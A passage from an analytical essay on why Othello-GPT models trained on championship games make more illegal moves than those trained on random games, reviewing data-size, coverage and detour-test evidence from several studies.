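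The comment was mainly about the random-game model's 0.01%, but it applies better to the championship model, whose board is harder to decode. At the best layer, the probe gets about six squares wrong. If these are all occupied, about 18% of the 34 discs on an average board have the wrong colour. A legal move needs at least two discs to have the right colours, one to trap and one at the far end of the line. If errors were independent, at least one would be wrong about a third of the time. Errors in the board are therefore more than large enough to account for an illegal-move rate of 5.17%.

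But the same calculation gives about 6% for the random-game model, which chooses an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The probe's errors therefore cannot all be errors in the board that the model uses. Some come from the black and white labels, which are harder to decode than "mine" and "theirs", and others may involve discs that do not affect the chosen move. The calculation shows only that a wrong board could be causing the championship model's illegal moves.

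One way to check is to collect the positions where the championship model's top choice is illegal, decode the board from its activations, and see whether the move would be legal on the decoded board. If it usually would, the model has learned the rule but is applying it to the wrong position. If not, either the model has learned the wrong rule or it chooses moves without using the decoded board. The check would work best with a "mine" and "theirs" probe, for the reasons given in the previous section.

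This claim is about which part of the computation fails, and all three explanations of why it fails are compatible with it. The championship model could have a poor record of the board because it saw too few games to learn how captures work, because it infers disc colours from experts' habits, or because it uses its capacity for strategy instead.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, and gjm never claimed that size explained the whole gap. Their predictions differ most clearly on the three tests in the table. "Equal numbers" means training one network on random games and another on the same number of expert games, then comparing them on the same positions. The choice of positions matters because each network has an advantage on the kind of game it was trained on. For games off expert lines, the table gives the expected change from the championship model's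 error rate on ordinary tournament games.

| Explanation | Equal numbers of random and expert games | Games off expert lines | A much larger set of expert games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few games | The gap nearly disappears | Errors rise little | Errors fall towards the random-game model's level everywhere |
| Too little coverage | The gap remains, mainly on positions that experts avoid | Errors rise sharply | Errors fall in expert games but remain high elsewhere |
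| A different task | The gap remains, including on expert positions | Errors rise moderately, because the model tracks the board less completely | Errors fall, but the board stays harder to decode unless the network is also larger |

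## Whether the gap remains when the number of games is equal

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained language models on subsets of Li and colleagues' random and championship games. When each subset had 20,000 games, the models trained on championship games chose fewer illegal moves than those trained on random games, the reverse of the original result.

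### Seven language models on subsets of the games

The seven models are GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest of which have 7 billion weights. Yuan and Søgaard trained two versions of each, one starting from weights pretrained on text and one without pretraining. They set aside the last 20,000 games of each kind for validation and testing, which left about 112,600 championship games and 23.8 million random ones for training.

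The table gives the illegal-move rates, in percent, of the models without language pretraining. Each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

| Training games | GPT-2 | Bart | T5 | Flan-T5 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, 2,000 | 49.8 | 25.2 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 27.8 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Random, 2,000 | 49.2 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 35.6 | 57.1 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
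| Championship, 20,000 | 17.7 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
| Random, 20,000 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| Championship, all | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Random, 200,000 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Random, 2 million | 10.4 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Random, all | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 | < 0.1 |

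At 20,000 games, championship training gives the lower error rate for all seven models, with and without pretraining. At 2,000 games, the same is true of every version except GPT-2 without pretraining, whose two rates are almost equal. When trained on all the games, GPT-2 comes close to the original 5.17% and 0.01%, so the gap between those rates is not specific to Li and colleagues' network.

All 14 versions also did better with 112,600 championship games than with 2 million random ones. Random games therefore gain their advantage only somewhere between 2 million and 23.8 million games. Based on these figures, if Li and colleagues had trained on just 112,000 random games, their model's illegal-move rate would probably have been between 14% and 27%, well above the championship model's.

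The rate on random games falls unevenly. GPT-2's rate drops by a factor of only 2.6 when the number of games rises a hundredfold, from 20,000 to 2 million, but by a factor of more than 100 with the next twelvefold increase. This fits the idea that a network improves suddenly once it learns a general method for computing the board. It also means nobody can reliably extrapolate the championship rates, which stop at 112,600 games, to 20 million.

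The results also bear on gjm's original guess that the network was too small to learn both rules and strategy. The Flan-T5 model has 3 billion weights, about 120 times as many as the championship model, but its illegal-move rate on championship games is still 3.6%. Yuan and Søgaard compared small, medium and large versions of their models at 20,000 games. The larger versions made fewer errors on both kinds of game, but improved more on random games. If learning strategy used up capacity needed for the rules, extra capacity should have helped more on championship games.

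### The two-move test

Yuan and Søgaard also had the models generate two moves in a row. At 20,000 games, championship training again gave the lower error rate for every model and version. GPT-2 without pretraining, for example, had an error rate of 34.7% on championship games and 70.8% on random games. At 2,000 games, the same GPT-2 was again the only exception, with 78.5% on championship games and 76.3% on random games. With all the games, its error rate was also higher on championship games, at 28.1% compared with 5.2% on random games.

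It is unclear what the two-move test measures. A model that picks an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time should fail to make two legal moves in a row only about 0.2% of the time, but GPT-2 trained on all the random games failed 5.2% of the time. Perhaps the model was not given its first move when it chose its second, but the paper does not specify this. The two-move results agree with the one-move results but add little to them.

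### Why a lower error rate may not mean better knowledge of the rules

The championship games may be an easier test, since a model's top choice is more likely to be legal where experts strongly favour one move. Familiar openings help too. Suppose, with an invented number, that a model gets the first 15 of its 59 predictions in each championship game right from memory and finds the rest as hard as in random games. GPT-2's random-game error rate of 26.8% at 20,000 games would then fall to 20.0%, not far from its actual 17.7% on championship games. Mistral's would fall from 34.4% to 25.7%, still far above its actual 14.8%. Memorised openings could therefore explain much of the difference for some models, but probably not for all.

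These results are good evidence that the random-game model gets its near-perfect score because of the number of games it was trained on. Nobody tested the two kinds of model on the same positions, so the results are not evidence that models learn the rules better from championship games.

The study has several other weaknesses:

- Yuan and Søgaard used default settings throughout and do not say how long each model trained. If every model made the same number of passes over its games, those with fewer games also had fewer updates to their weights. This matters little when the two sets are equal in size, but it could exaggerate the benefit of more games.
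- For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the model fixed. If they did this for the versions without pretraining too, most of those models' weights kept their random starting values.
- Some rates rise with more data. Bart goes from 14.2% at 200,000 random games to 16.3% at 2 million, and the pretrained Flan-T5 goes from 25.4% at 20,000 to 45.0% at 200,000 before dropping to 8.7%. With one figure per setting, it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.
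- The shortest championship record has four moves, fewer than any complete game of Othello, so the set includes at least one unfinished or damaged record.

The study also does not compare board decoding by number of games. Yuan and Søgaard did compare pairs of models trained on 20,000 games. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measured how well the two then matched. Neither kind of game gave consistently better matches. But two models' activations can match even if neither model represents the board correctly, so this comparison does not replace a probe.

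### Chess models trained on 500,000 games of each kind

A chess study supplies some of what is missing. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks with 86 million weights on random games and on games between human players or chess engines, which they call curated games. The two smallest sets have 500,000 games each, one of random games and the other, Millionbase, of high-quality games. The larger sets contain 2 million and 10 million random games, 8 million games the chess engine Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

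Their main test is stricter than measuring how often a model makes illegal moves. They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. They can't check every sequence, so they search for counterexamples. An attacking program plays White and always moves legally, while the model plays Black and always makes its top choice. Each game starts with ten moves taken from the model's training games, and the attack succeeds if the model picks an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. They ran 1,000 games for each attack on each model.

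The attackers differ in how they choose White's moves:

- The lookahead attack tries each legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. A variant adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies.
- The board attack picks the move that makes a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible.
- The detour attack, taken from earlier work, picks the legal move that the model considers least likely.
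- Two baselines pick a random legal move or the legal move that the model considers most likely.

The next table gives results, in percent, for models trained in the ordinary way to predict the next move. "Pieces decoded" is a linear probe's accuracy on squares that are occupied or that the probe predicts to be occupied, so the many empty squares don't inflate the score. The lookahead column uses the variant that adds up all the illegal replies.

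| Training games | Illegal moves in new games of the same kind | Pieces decoded | Lookahead attack succeeds | Illegal move forced by random White moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 3.66 | 60.1 | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 3.60 | 74.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 |
| Random, 2 million | 0.86 | 78.6 | 99.9 | 29.8 |
| Random, 10 million | 0.14 | 88.1 | 99.4 | 9.3 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 0.23 | 88.6 | 64.4 | 12.1 |
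| Lichess, 16 million | 0.15 | 91.8 | 48.1 | 4.9 |

When trained on 500,000 games each, the two chess models have almost the same illegal-move rate on their own kind of game. The probe finds the pieces more accurately in the Millionbase model, even though the random set contains 29% more moves because random games are longer. As in Othello, though, each model was tested on its own kind of game, and some boards may be easier to decode than others.

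Against a White player who moves at random, the Millionbase model picks an illegal move in 72.4% of games, compared with 60.9% for the model trained on random games, even though its games are shorter on average and so give it fewer chances to go wrong. The unfamiliar positions that random moves produce can explain at most part of this difference, because the Millionbase model also does worse (48.4% against 27.2%) when White plays the model's own preferred moves, which should stay closer to expert play.

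The last column counts only illegal moves because the total success rates are misleading for a comparison with Othello. By that total, random White moves defeat the random-game chess model in 95.4% of games and the Millionbase model in 82.3%. The total includes wrong predictions that the game has ended, which Othello-GPT cannot make because it has no token for the end of a game. It probably also includes breakdowns in very long games. Balogh and Jelasity trained on games of up to 150 moves and found that many models suddenly become unreliable beyond that length. Illegal moves and wrong endings, the two listed causes of failure, don't account for the whole total, and the shortfall is largest for the models with the longest games. This problem would not arise in Othello, where no game exceeds 60 moves.

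The models trained on millions of curated games look much harder to attack than the model trained on 10 million random games, partly because they play to win, which shortens their games. Against random White moves, the Lichess model's games last about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games.

Balogh and Jelasity also suspected that the Lichess model was steering games back to familiar positions, so they replaced its opening moves with random ones. The lookahead attack originally succeeded in about 39% of games, but this rose to 66.7% after ten random moves per player, 78.5% after 20 and 86.4% after 30.

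### What happens when the training target changes

Balogh and Jelasity also trained each model with another target, which teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the legal options instead of rewarding only the move in the recorded game. Chess moves take two tokens, or three when a pawn is promoted, so the target is first an even spread over the squares with a movable piece and then an even spread over the squares that the chosen piece can reach.

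This comes close to testing the third explanation, that predicting expert moves is a different task from learning which moves are legal. The model is still trained only on positions from expert games, but it no longer has to learn which moves experts prefer. The change reduces the illegal-move rate only from 3.60% to 3.29% with the 500,000 Millionbase games, but from 0.23% to 0.09% with the Stockfish games and from 0.15% to 0.02% with the Lichess games. It does not help with random games, where the players already chose evenly among the legal moves.

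The prediction task seems to matter with millions of games, but hardly at all with 500,000. If the same is true of Othello, the task is unlikely to be the main reason for the championship model's 5.17%, since that model had only 112,400 games. The new target also tells the network which legal moves no player made, so its benefit at larger sizes could come from better coverage of moves as well as from removing strategy.

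The attacks succeed more often against most models trained with this target. Random White moves defeat the Lichess model in 91.4% of games instead of 10.7%. Much of this increase seems to come from the 150-move problem, because a model that treats all legal moves alike rarely beats its opponent, and its games last about 132 moves. If only illegal moves count as successes, the attack's success rate rises from 4.9% to 15.1%.

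Another training method teaches the network both to predict the next move and to make the board readable by a linear probe. The share of pieces decoded correctly from the Millionbase model rises from 74.7% to 96.8%, but the model's illegal-move rate stays at 3.6%. For these models, making the board easier for a probe to read does not lead to more legal moves. The small changes in activations that would improve the probe's accuracy are also almost unrelated to those that would improve next-move prediction.

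Balogh and Jelasity ran a version of the check suggested in the previous section, testing whether illegal moves forced by the board attack would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. At 500,000 games, 38.6% of the random-game chess model's illegal moves and 30.5% of the Millionbase model's would have been legal on that board. A mistake in the decoded board therefore does not explain most of the illegal moves. The same could be true of the championship Othello model, although chess has many more ways to break a rule even with a correct board, such as moving a piece that is shielding the king from check.

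### What carries over to Othello

The chess results make it more likely that training on a few million expert Othello games would bring the illegal-move rate on expert games well below 1%. They also agree with Yuan and Søgaard's finding that random games have no clear advantage when the training sets are the same size and each model is tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

The chess numbers should not be applied to Othello. Chess moves in this notation name both the starting square and the destination, and pieces never change colour, so a network can usually update the board by moving one piece. An Othello move can flip discs in up to eight directions. An Othello network may therefore need more games to find a general method, as the sharp drop after 2 million random games in Yuan and Søgaard's results suggests.

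More data can also make up for a narrow set of examples outside board games. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a model that learns from an expert's movements to predict what each action will do in Four Rooms, a small grid world. After 150 expert trajectories, the model predicts what the expert would usually do, whatever action it is given. After 300,000 such trajectories, it responds to the actions almost perfectly. But Four Rooms is so small that 300,000 trajectories may include nearly every action in every place, which no set of expert Othello games could do.

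### The missing Othello experiment

Nobody appears to have trained the same Othello network on random and championship datasets of several sizes and then tested every version on both kinds of game. The missing part of this comparison that would take the least computing is a network of Li and colleagues' design trained on 112,400 random games. Computing power is not the obstacle, since Balogh and Jelasity trained each of their chess models, which are more than three times as large, in between 70 minutes and 37 hours on a single graphics processor.

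The large expert set is harder to find, because Li and colleagues' two archives contain only 140,526 tournament games. Games between Othello programs could be used instead. Yamana's *Egaroucid Free Training Data* offers 52 million games between two programs, Egaroucid and Edax. Each game starts with 8 to 59 random moves, with a million games for each number, and the programs play the rest. An older set has 2 million games that Egaroucid played against itself after 10 to 19 random moves.

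The games with 8 to 27 random moves add up to 20 million, the size of the original random set. The programs choose at least 33 of the 60 moves in a full-length game, and up to 850 million moves across all the games. The network would still need the random opening moves as input, since it cannot work out the board without them. But the training penalty should be calculated without them, as Yamana advises for positions from the random openings. Otherwise the network could learn the rules from random play. Even the million games with only eight random moves contain 8 million random moves, more than all the moves in the championship training set.

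Those games may also include many repeats. Yamana's separate list has 67,245 positions after eight moves, apparently counting mirror images once, so a million games would reach each one about 15 times on average. If the programs always play the same move in a given position, they will often continue the game identically, and duplicates would have to be removed before counting.

Every network should then be tested on the same positions, some from random games and some from expert games, because its score can depend on which kind of game the positions come from. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human chess games to output the exact position after every move, including details such as castling rights. Their largest networks got the whole position right 99.95% to 99.99% of the time on new human games, but only 96.60% to 99.03% of the time on random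 games cut to the same lengths. Without the cut, one network's score fell from 98.71% to 61.19%, because random chess games last longer. Othello games are nearly all about 60 moves long, but the two kinds of test position should still be matched by move number and number of legal moves.

Testing only the top choice would miss some errors. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the random-game model assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58, although the top choice is almost always legal. They also distinguish between illegal moves onto occupied squares, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Sorting errors this way would show whether the championship model misrepresents the discs' colours, whose turn it is, or even which squares are full. For random test games, the score used in *MetaOthello* would also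 help, because it accounts for differences in the number of legal moves by measuring how much of the avoidable uncertainty a model has removed.

Training on the Egaroucid games could also separate the effects of variety in positions and variety in moves, which gjm distinguished. These games start from random openings, so they reach a much wider range of positions than tournament games do, but the programs choose only moves that they rate as good. If a network trained on 20 million of these games still picked illegal moves on random test positions, a narrow set of openings could not be the reason.

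## What happens when play leaves the expert lines

The championship model picks an illegal move 5.17% of the time in games between tournament players. If such games cover too little of Othello, the model should do much worse in positions that those players would never reach. Two groups have tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, the model almost never finishes a legal game when a tenth of its moves are random. In the other, it picks a legal move about 95% of the time in completely random games, about as often as in tournament games.

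### The detour test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had each of Li and colleagues' two trained models play both sides of whole games. At each turn the model played its top-ranked move, but with a fixed probability the test substituted another legal move, called a detour. A detour was either a random legal move or, in the adversarial version, the legal move that the model ranked lowest, as in Balogh and Jelasity's detour attack on chess models. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

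| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random detours | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship model, adversarial detours | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random-game model, random detours | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random-game model, adversarial detours | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The standard errors in the paper match samples of about 100 games per setting, so a score of 1% probably means one legal game. Small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the two models is far too large for that.

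The random-game model's scores also rule out some faults in the test. If the test had inserted illegal detours, for example, or required moves after a game was over, the random-game model would have failed too. That model seems to make slightly more mistakes than usual, however. It failed in about 18 of 800 games across the eight settings with detours, whereas an illegal-move rate of 0.01% would lead to about five failures.

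Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with taxi routes in Manhattan, where a model trained on random routes handled detours much better than models trained on the shortest routes.

### Games without detours

The championship model's perfect score without detours looks odd given its 5.17% illegal-move rate. If each of the 59 predictions in a full game had an independent 5.17% chance of being illegal, only about 4% of games (0.9483⁵⁹) would be legal throughout.

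However, the 100 games may not all be different. A model that always plays its top choice will play the same game whenever it starts from the same moves. If the test supplied only the opening move, there could be at most four different games, one for each opening, but longer starting sequences taken from recorded games could produce many more. Which of these the test used isn't clear from Vafa and colleagues' description, but their released code should show it.

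Even four games would be informative. At an error rate of 5.17% per move, the chance that all four would be legal is about 4 in a million. The model's errors must therefore be much rarer on its own most probable lines than in tournament games. This makes sense, because a model's most probable continuation usually appears often in its training games, or at least resembles many of them. Strong players often choose other moves, so even tournament games frequently depart from the model's most probable lines.

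So a fairer baseline than 100% for judging the effect of non-expert moves is the share of new tournament games in which all 59 of the model's top choices would be legal. That share is about 4% if the errors are independent, and higher if they cluster in certain games. The championship model's score of 5% when a tenth of its moves are random is close to this baseline. Most of the fall from 100% could happen because the game leaves the lines the model ranks highest, whether or not it also leaves the expert lines.

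Vafa and colleagues write that earlier tests show the two Othello models performing similarly. But over 59 predictions, legal-move rates of 99.99% and 94.83% correspond to about 99% and 4% of games without an error. Li and colleagues' figures therefore already implied much of the gap in the detour test.

### The error rate after a detour

At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of games contain no detour, and presumably all of these are legal. Since 66% of games were legal overall, the other 11 percentage points must come from the 45% of games with at least one detour, which means about a quarter of those games stayed legal. The same calculation gives about a third for adversarial detours, but with so few games the difference could easily be chance.

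A simple model can turn these scores into error rates per move. Suppose that the championship model makes no errors before the first detour and then picks an illegal move with probability *e* at every turn. Let *p* be the chance of a detour. If the first detour comes at prediction *k*, there are 59 − *k* predictions left, and the game gets through each of them with probability *s*. The expected share of legal games is

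(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + Σ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ *p* *s*⁵⁹⁻ᵏ,

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to 59. The first term covers games without a detour.

The value of *s* depends on whether the test counts an illegal choice that a detour then replaces. If it counts only the moves actually played, the replacement keeps the game valid, and *s* = 1 − *e*(1 − *p*). If it counts every choice, *s* = 1 − *e*. Vafa and colleagues report the share of valid sequences, which suggests that only the played moves count, but this too would need to be checked against the code.

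The next table compares the measured scores with those this calculation gives for *e* = 5.17%. The last two rows show the error rate that would produce the measured scores. Of these figures, only the measured scores appear in the paper.

| Chance of a random detour | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured legal games (%) | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected at *e* = 5.17%, only played moves count (%) | 68 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
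| Expected at *e* = 5.17%, every choice counts (%) | 67 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Error rate that fits, only played moves count (%) | 6 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Error rate that fits, every choice counts (%) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

At a detour rate of 1%, the tournament error rate fits well under either rule. After a single random move, the model chooses its own moves again, and the positions that follow seem about as difficult for it as those in an unfamiliar tournament game.

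The two rules lead to different conclusions at higher detour rates. If only played moves count, frequent detours should help the model, because each detour is a legal move it did not have to find. At a 50% detour rate, the model chooses only about half the moves, so 22% of games should be legal, but only one in 100 was. To produce that result, the model's error rate would have to be about 16%, three times the rate in tournament games. One legal game in 100 is consistent with a true share of up to about 5%, but even at 5% the error rate would be about 10%.

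If every choice counts, an error rate of 6% to 8%, only slightly above 5.17%, fits all four scores. At a detour rate of 50%, the expected score is 5%, and a sample of 100 games would contain at most one legal game about 4% of the time. The measured scores are still slightly lower than expected.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout the game, which is surely not exactly true. The assumption would fail most seriously if errors were concentrated in some games. If half of all games had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 10%, the average would be 5%, yet more than half of the games would be legal. The measured scores are too low for errors to be this concentrated unless the average error rate is well above the values in the table.

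### The championship model on random games

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, measured the error rate more directly. They generated 1,000 Othello games by choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn. For each value of *n*, they gave the model the first *n* moves of each of these games and checked whether its next move was legal. Unlike in the detour test, the model's choices never affect the game, so one illegal choice does not affect the rest of the score.

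The model picked a legal move 95% of the time on average, but it was least accurate in the middle of the game. Its accuracy was below average after sequences of 10 to 30 random moves, and after 15 moves it was 88%. With 1,000 games, the standard error of the 88% is about one percentage point, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the dip.

Rohekar and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised enough simple statistics to manage the start of the game. Later, the number of legal moves grows, then shrinks as the board fills. They therefore restricted their main experiments to sequences of 10 to 30 moves. To check that the games were unfamiliar, they compared how often the last two to six moves of a sequence occur in the training games, and found a clear difference between random games and held-out real games.

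This is almost certainly the model that Vafa and colleagues tested. Rohekar and colleagues describe it as Li and colleagues' model trained on about 132,000 real games, although Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,400. The larger figure probably refers to the source of the data, since the bigger of the two archives contains 132,921 games. Li and colleagues report only one championship model, but Rohekar and colleagues do not name the file they used, so a different version remains possible.

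They also looked inside the model for signs of when it would fail. They applied statistical tests to the last layer's attention patterns, which show how much each earlier move contributes to the current prediction, to infer a graph of which moves depend on which others. In one example, Black's second move is possible only because Black's opening move flipped a certain disc, and the graph links those two moves and leaves out White's reply.

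For each sequence they calculated a confidence score,

*R* = *H*(independent) − *H*(dependent),

where each *H* is the entropy, or spread, of the p-values from the tests that found two moves independent or dependent. A high score means that the tests separated the two groups clearly. The model picked legal moves more often when *R* was high, and the difference in average score between legal and illegal choices was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. Removing the attention heads with the lowest scores also did less damage to the model's accuracy than removing those with the highest.

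The championship model's attention partly predicts its illegal moves in random games, but this does not explain why it makes them. Sequences that resemble the training games could produce both clearer attention and better predictions, which would fit the coverage explanation. But a model with too few examples of how captures work could also have clear attention in some positions and unclear attention in others. *R* would be better evidence about the cause only if it predicted errors among equally unfamiliar sequences.

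### Whether the two results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in scoring. A model that is 95% accurate on each of 59 predictions gets through only about 5% of games without an error. The dip in accuracy in the middle of the game hardly changes this. If the error rate were 10% for sequences of 10 to 30 moves and about 2% elsewhere, the average error rate would still be about 5%, and the model would still get through about 5% of games without an error.

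How much the two results still disagree depends on the scoring rule, which is unclear. If every choice in the detour test counts, the model's error rate after detours is 6% to 8%, reasonably close to the 5% in random games. If only played moves count, the error rate reaches 16% at the highest detour rate, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The model still chooses half of the moves in that setting, so the games differ from random ones, but there is no obvious reason why mixing random and expert-like moves should produce about three times the error rate of random moves alone.

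The agreement under the rule that counts every choice is some evidence that Vafa and colleagues' program uses that rule, but not strong evidence, because the two tests could also differ in how they start games or handle passes. Anyone with the public model could settle this by running the detour test and recording every illegal choice, including those that a detour replaces.

### Poor coverage or too few games

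The detour test is weaker evidence for poor coverage than its steep fall in accuracy suggests, because that fall is measured from games that follow the model's own top-ranked moves. Compared with ordinary tournament games, the error rate may rise by as little as one to three percentage points, which training on too few games would explain equally well.

The result on random games is more of a problem for the coverage explanation. The model's average error rate is about 5% on random games, compared with 5.17% on tournament games. Random games contain many moves that strong players avoid, and after about a dozen moves they almost never match a recorded tournament game. A model that relied heavily on shortcuts that work only in expert play should have done clearly worse on them.

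The two averages could still hide a sharp rise in errors in part of the game. After 15 moves, many tournament games are still close to a known opening, and the championship model may make almost no errors there, so a 12% error rate at the same point in random games would be a large increase. Later in the game, random positions might be easier than tournament ones, which would bring the averages back together. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues do not break down the 5.17% by move number. If the model made no errors in the first 15 predictions of a tournament game, its error rate over the other 44 would be 6.9%, and 12% would be less surprising by comparison.

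Adversarial detours offer another weak test. They use the legal moves that the championship model ranks lowest, which should be mostly moves that experts avoid. Poor coverage would make these detours more harmful than random ones. At a detour rate of 1%, where the scores are still far from zero, the model did slightly better with adversarial detours (70% against 66%), though the difference could be due to chance. But a random legal move is often bad too, so the two kinds of detour may take the game about equally far from expert play.

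Nobody has run either test on a random-game model trained on only about 112,000 games, but its performance can be roughly estimated from the illegal-move rate of 14% to 27% derived from Yuan and Søgaard's results. At 14%, it would complete about one game in 7,000 without choosing an illegal move. Even with half of its moves replaced and only the played moves counted, about 1% of its games would be legal. This is as low as the championship model's score, even though the small random-game model would have seen every kind of legal move, including the bad ones.

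A score near zero in the detour test therefore does not show what caused the errors, because any model with an error rate of several percent will fail nearly every game, whether it learned from expert games or random ones. Like Li and colleagues' original measurements, the test cannot separate the effect of the kind of training games from the effect of their number.

The championship model's estimated 5% error rate on random games is lower than that of any of the seven models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on 2 million random games without language pretraining. The lowest error rate among those seven was 7.7%. Taken at face value, this means the championship model learned more about legal moves in random games from 112,400 expert games than the other models did from about 18 times as many random games. That would be evidence against the idea that expert games are poor material for learning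 the rules.

This comparison is unreliable because the networks and training procedures differ. A small random-game network with Li and colleagues' design and training procedure could do much better than Yuan and Søgaard's models. If its error rate on random games were well below 5%, the case for poor coverage would be much stronger.

The evidence so far modestly favours too few training games over poor coverage as the main cause of the championship model's errors in random games. Poor coverage probably adds some errors, most likely between about moves 10 and 30, where the model does worst. The different prediction task could also add some if it leads the model to track the board less completely. A taxi-route experiment in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, since less probable routes were associated with weaker internal signals of the current position.

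Two checks would help without any new training. One is to plot the championship model's error rate by move number for both tournament and random games, matching positions by their number of legal moves. If a gap between the two error rates opened early and then closed, that would support the explanation that the training data covers the opening and middle game poorly. The other is to repeat the detour test with the model's second choice in place of a random move. The second choice also takes the model off its preferred line, but it is usually a move a strong player might make. If these detours caused nearly as many errors per move as random ones, move quality would matter little, and the championship model's trouble would be with unfamiliar positions of any kind.

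## Whether the models treat the same board alike after different move orders

Two orders of moves can lead to the same Othello board, after which the same continuations are legal. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both orders, and different ones after orders that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues turned these requirements into two tests, compression and distinction, and ran them on both of Li and colleagues' models. The random-game model scored almost perfectly. The championship model did badly on both tests and got 0.00 on compression, but its scores are hard to interpret because a model can lose points just by predicting what experts do.

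### Why the tests look beyond the next move

A model can pass a next-move test without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh, whatever discs are on the board, makes no mistake until a column fills up. With columns 1,000 discs high, its top choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

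Longer continuations expose such a model. A column with room for one more disc and an empty column both allow the next move, but only the empty one allows two moves in a row. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that if two states have different futures, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many moves long.

A network almost never gives a move a probability of exactly zero, so the tests use an acceptance threshold to define which moves the model allows. In the main tests, the model allows a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%, given the moves before it.

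### How compression is scored

For Othello, the compression test has four steps:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached.
2. Take the two sequences of moves that led to it, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The shortest possible example is d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3.
3. Have the model play 30 continuations to the end of the game after *s*₁, drawing each move according to the model's own probabilities but only from moves above 1%.
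4. Give the model the same 30 continuations after *s*₂ and check that every move still gets more than 1%.

The board scores 1 if every move passes and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score over all boards tested. Drawing more continuations can lower this average but not raise it, so the published score is an upper bound.

Most of these boards must come from about the first eight moves. Yamana's list of positions implies about 269,000 possible boards after eight moves, if mirror images count separately. A thousand games form about 500,000 pairs, so if all those boards were equally likely, only about two pairs would share a board. Random play reaches some boards more often than others, which raises that number somewhat, but shared boards still become rare quickly. Each continuation therefore has more than 50 moves left, and 30 continuations give about 1,600 checks per board.

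### How distinction is scored

The distinction test starts from two different boards that random games reached after the same number of moves. The sequences d3 c3 f5 e3 and d3 e3 f5 c3 would produce a suitable pair. Black can play c4 only after the first sequence, so that move is enough to tell the boards apart.

Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal on the first board and illegal on the second. Let *B*ₘ be the model's version of this set, the shortest continuations that it allows after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. The two scores are

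recall = the share of *B* that the model allows after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂,

precision = the share of *B*ₘ that is legal on the first board and illegal on the second.

Low recall means the model misses real differences between boards, and low precision means it makes distinctions that don't exist under the rules. *B* and *B*ₘ are too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimated *B* from 30 random legal continuations of the first board and *B*ₘ from 30 continuations generated by the model.

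### The scores

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random-game | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each test used 1,000 samples, and no standard error is above 0.01, so chance does not explain the differences. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the random-game model, unlike the championship model, has recovered the true structure of the game. They interpret the championship model as failing to group together most pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

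Their remark that the two models perform similarly on the older measures is true only in that both do far better than an untrained network. Li and colleagues had already found large gaps between the models in both illegal moves and board decoding. The same model does better on the older measures and the new tests. The new claim, that the championship model's knowledge of the board is incoherent, depends on what the scores measure.

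### How little it takes to score zero

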